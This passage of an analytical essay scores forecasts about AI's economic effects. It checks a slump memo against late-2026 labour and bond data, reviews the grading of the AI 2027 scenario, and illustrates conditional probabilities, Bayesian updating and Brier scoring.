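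The Nasdaq claim shows why a scenario should name its measures. "The Nasdaq" usually means the Composite, which closed at 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its October record, which was therefore near 27,600. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies, passed 30,000, so a scorer who chose the index afterwards could judge the claim either true or false.

GDP and wages matched the memo partly because of inflation. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) puts real growth in the third quarter at 4.3%, more than the 3.4% in Pringle's earlier article. With prices rising at nearly 4%, growth before inflation was about 8%. In the memo, real wages fall because displaced professionals crowd into other jobs. In 2026 pay grew at a fairly ordinary 3%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, and prices grew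 faster, partly because energy costs rose with the conflict in Iran. The memo was right about the direction of real wages, but that is weak evidence for its mechanism.

The labour claims failed by a wide margin. In the memo, October 2026 has 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people for each, or 9.4 million unemployed. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, that is an unemployment rate of 5.5%. The actual October rate was 4.1%, with about 0.9 unemployed people per opening.

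The memo was also wrong about the mix of openings. In its scenario, white-collar openings collapse while blue-collar ones hold steady, but nearly the reverse happened in October. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy must have fallen. One month of a noisy survey doesn't settle much, though, and posting a job isn't the same as filling it. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4%.

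Bond yields have moved away from the memo's path. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.07% on 3 December, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market brief. It would have to fall by almost 1.9 points by about February to match the memo, in which investors foresee weak consumption. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.93%, so a large part of the 5.07% is a real return. A forecaster would expect a high real return if companies were competing for savings to build data centres, though the Federal Reserve also raised its rate in September for the first time since 2023. High rates give the central bank more room to cut in a slump, but inflation of 3.7% could make it slow to do so.

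A correct claim supports a scenario only to the extent that the scenario made it more likely than rival scenarios did. The memo got about half its claims right, but a simple tally would be misleading because those claims concern share prices and growth, which any story about an AI boom would also predict. The claims it got wrong concern layoffs, job openings and bond yields, where the memo differs from a boom story.

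The November jobs report isn't evidence that the memo's chain has begun, though someone looking for confirmation could easily misread it that way. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0% because 178,000 people left the labour force. The largest loss Rainey lists was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The chain could still begin later.

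### How AI 2027 has scored

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is easier to score because it includes numbers for that purpose. It is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and build AI that surpasses people at all tasks by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their best guess, with 2027 as the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. That makes it closer to a forecast than the memo is.

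AI Futures Project published the first grading of its *AI 2027* scenario on 12 February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a pace of about 0.2. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

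Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace. The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of the 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

The scenario's rapid takeoff takes place during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would fall 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing and research staff to slow, which moves their range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

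In August the group graded the scenario again, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and put the pace at 70–90%. The two gradings aren't directly comparable, because the group had dropped the 2025 predictions for test scores and computing, including the very slow SWE-bench one, and had split one estimate into two. It judged the early-2026 chapter, on automated coding, to be very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects into a national effort, was less accurate. The largest numerical error was on how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The group wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey, since AI does seem more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but forecasters who replace a measure after scoring badly on it can't learn much from their record.

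People have an incentive to grade their own predictions generously, so outside views help. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm whose staff had expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions had come uncomfortably close to reality. Todd's scoring of other AI forecasts is consistent with this, since nearly everyone had expected progress to be slower than it was.

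### Early hits on AI and later economic links

*AI 2027* also makes a few economic claims about late 2026, and these have done worse than its claims about AI. The scenario has the stock market rising 30% during 2026, but the S&P 500 had risen 7% by mid-November. It also has AI taking some jobs and creating others, which is too vague to test. Its claim that the job market for junior programmers would be in turmoil looks better, given the gap in young workers' employment.

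AI revenue has kept up with the forecast much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the leading company to be earning $55 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July, so the larger was already earning at least $50 billion. A forecaster who had used AI revenue as a proxy for the rest of the scenario would have been wrong about the stock market.

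The early and late parts of the story rest on different evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast up to 2026 came largely from extending straight trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. After that, it depends on AI speeding up AI research, and they thought events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster. Data from 2025 can test the trends, but not what happens when millions of people lose their salaries, because that hasn't happened yet.

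By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two theories. Suppose one forecaster expects an AI slump, another expects an AI boom, and both gave an 80% chance that AI would write most code at leading labs by 2026. If that happens, the ratio is 80/80, or 1, and the odds between slump and boom don't change. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the related point that people can agree about test scores and still disagree about what the progress leads to.

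Pushing back the dates in *AI 2027* would have made no sense if it had been graded as badly as the memo's labour claims. Slow progress in the predicted direction suggests a later date, but movement in the opposite direction, as with job openings, suggests that the predicted link is missing, or at least that something stronger is hiding it.

### Five conditions and two very different probabilities

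Flight's Citadel Securities reply to the memo lists five conditions for a sustained fall in demand, which can serve as a worked example. The probabilities in the rest of this section only illustrate the method and are not anyone's estimates.

Someone with no opinion might give each condition 50% and treat them as independent. The chance of all five is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Fifty percent is plausible for a single claim about AI with a deadline. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own year-ahead predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, or 48% full hits.

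Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages can produce too low an estimate. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and multiplied them to get 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was flawed because a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, so his chances should rise as he goes.

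Shared causes can greatly raise the chance that all five conditions hold, even when each condition's own chance stays at 50%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI improves extremely fast. Each condition has a 90% chance if it does and a 40% chance if it doesn't, so each still has an overall chance of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%. But the chance of all five is 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵, or about 13%, roughly four times the 3% they would have if they were independent.

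A forecaster can avoid assuming independence by asking for each chance given that the earlier conditions hold.

| Condition | Chance, given those above | All conditions so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption speeds up markedly | 50% | 50% |
| AI replaces nearly all labour | 70% | 35% |
| Governments offer no fiscal response | 80% | 28% |
| Investment absorbs almost none of the gains | 80% | 22% |
| Computing grows without constraint | 70% | 16% |

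The result is about 16%, five times the 3% obtained from the same list. Neither figure is very useful until someone defends the inputs, and two of these are hard to defend. Congress passed large relief packages in 2008, 2009 and 2020, so an 80% chance of no response to mass unemployment looks far too high. Changing it to 10% cuts the total to 2%. A 70% chance that AI replaces nearly all labour by, say, 2030 is also extreme. Changing that to 5% as well cuts the total to about 0.1%.

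Conditions can also work against each other. Faster adoption raises demand for chips, which makes unconstrained computing less likely. Higher unemployment makes a government response more likely. Flight's scenario therefore probably has well under a 16% chance of happening. Multiplying five separate guesses would also give a low probability, but that method is wrong because it ignores how the conditions affect each other.

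### Shorter routes to a slump

Even if Flight's list has a low probability, a slump may not, because a slump can happen with fewer conditions. The fault-tree experiment suggests that people who study one list will underestimate how likely the routes it omits are. Two routes seem worth estimating separately through the end of 2030.

On the displacement route, AI layoffs remove spending worth at least 2% of GDP within two years (20%). Price cuts and new investment fail to replace it in time (50%), and interest-rate cuts and government payments are too late or too small (50%). Multiplying these probabilities gives 5%.

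The other route starts with a fall in investment. AI companies cut their building by half within a year (25%), other spending doesn't fill the gap (50%), and the policy response is again too late or too small (50%). Multiplying these gives a probability of about 6%. Half of Citadel Securities' $650 billion figure for AI investment is about 1% of GDP. With a loop gain of 0.5, the total loss would be near 2%, minus any part that falls on foreign chipmakers. This route can start without any AI job losses, though firms under pressure might then automate more.

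The two routes overlap, because a bust could cause layoffs and layoffs could frighten investors. If both happen 1% of the time, the chance of at least one is 5% + 6% − 1%, or 10%.

Forecasters can check a scenario's probability against the base rate. If recessions start in 15% of years, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one recession over four years is 1 − 0.85⁴, or 48%. Giving the AI route a 10% probability therefore means that about a fifth of the recession risk comes from that route. If the multiplication had produced 45%, it would imply that nearly all the recession risk before 2031 comes from the AI route, and the forecaster should check the inputs.

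People who argue about "the slump" often mean different things by it, so the outcomes need separate definitions and separate numbers.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | How to recognise it | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting contraction | A slump starts, and real GDP is still below its old peak three years later | 2% |
| Temporary slump | Real GDP falls for at least two quarters but regains its peak within three years | 8% |
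| Slower growth | No slump, but growth averages below 1.5% a year as spending lags | 20% |
| None of these | Spending keeps up, or booms | 70% |

The split depends on two more judgements. The first is that a fifth of the slumps last, since most balancing responses arrive within three years even when they are late. The second is that growth slows in two-thirds of the cases where at least one route begins but no slump follows. At least one route begins about 40% of the time (20 + 25, minus 5 for overlap), and a quarter of those cases become slumps. Slower growth therefore gets two-thirds of the remaining 30%, or about 20%.

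In these terms, Flight mostly argued that the 2% should be tiny, while CitriniResearch's scenario, which runs to June 2028, would fit either kind of slump.

These numbers are less exact than they look. If each of the three inputs on the displacement route could be 50% higher or a third lower, the 5% could be anywhere from 1.5% to 17%. That range matters more than the 5% estimate, and it widens as the chain gets longer.

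### Writing a scenario that others can score

The experiments imply that a forecaster should write out both loops in the same detail. A displacement story with company names beside a cost-deflation story in one sentence will tilt any reader, including its author. A good test is whether each story has about as many links, dates and named examples as the other. Each link then needs a size, a delay and something observable, as in this example:

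| Link | Size to state | Delay to state | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers | 2% of exposed jobs a year | Months | Layoffs and openings in exposed occupations |
| Lost pay cuts spending | 90 cents per lost dollar, once savings run out | Two to three quarters | Spending in cities with many exposed workers |
| Weak sales speed up automation | 0.3–0.5% of jobs for each 1% of lost sales | One to two quarters | AI budgets at firms whose sales are falling |
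| AI lowers prices | Half of firms' savings passed on | About a year | Fees for tax preparation compared with haircuts |
| Lower prices raise sales | Price elasticity of 1.2 | About a year | Number of clients served, not revenue |
| Sales and profits raise investment | Yearly change in AI spending | Often before the savings arrive | Building plans and new debt of data-centre operators |

Once the table is filled in, a reader can calculate the loop gain and see that the two middle links, which the loops depend on most, have the least data. A forecaster who can't name any indicator to watch for a link should widen the range for that link.

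Forecasters should also decide in advance when they will revise their forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) plan to do so every quarter. In the three months before that update, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above its whole staff of programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A fixed schedule doesn't prevent large changes like that one, but it does stop forecasters from revising only when the news is exciting.

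Monthly figures are too noisy for scoring scenarios. The November report that showed a loss of 6,000 jobs also cut the previous two months' gains by 78,000. Forecasters would lose little by using three-month averages and waiting for revisions, because the links above take quarters to have an effect.

The forecaster should say beforehand what each result would do to the probability. Suppose someone gives the displacement route 5%. That person thinks a rise in white-collar openings in autumn 2026 would happen 40% of the time if such a slump were coming by 2030, and 70% of the time otherwise. After the October data, the probability is

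(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.020/0.685, or about 3%.

If a slump were coming on the memo's own schedule, with a recession by the second quarter of 2027, such a rise should be much less likely, perhaps 10%. The same 5% then falls to about 0.7%. The October figures nearly rule out the memo's dates but only modestly weaken the case for its mechanism, a difference that a verdict of "right" or "wrong" on the whole memo would miss.

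*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

Once the dates pass, forecasters can grade their probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The memo's job-openings claim didn't come true, so a reader who had given it 80% in February would have scored 0.64, and one who had given it 20% would have scored 0.04. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Scoring each link separately gives a forecaster dozens of results by 2030 instead of one. Predictions whose dates have passed should stay in the average, because dropping the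 misses would lower it without improving the forecasts.
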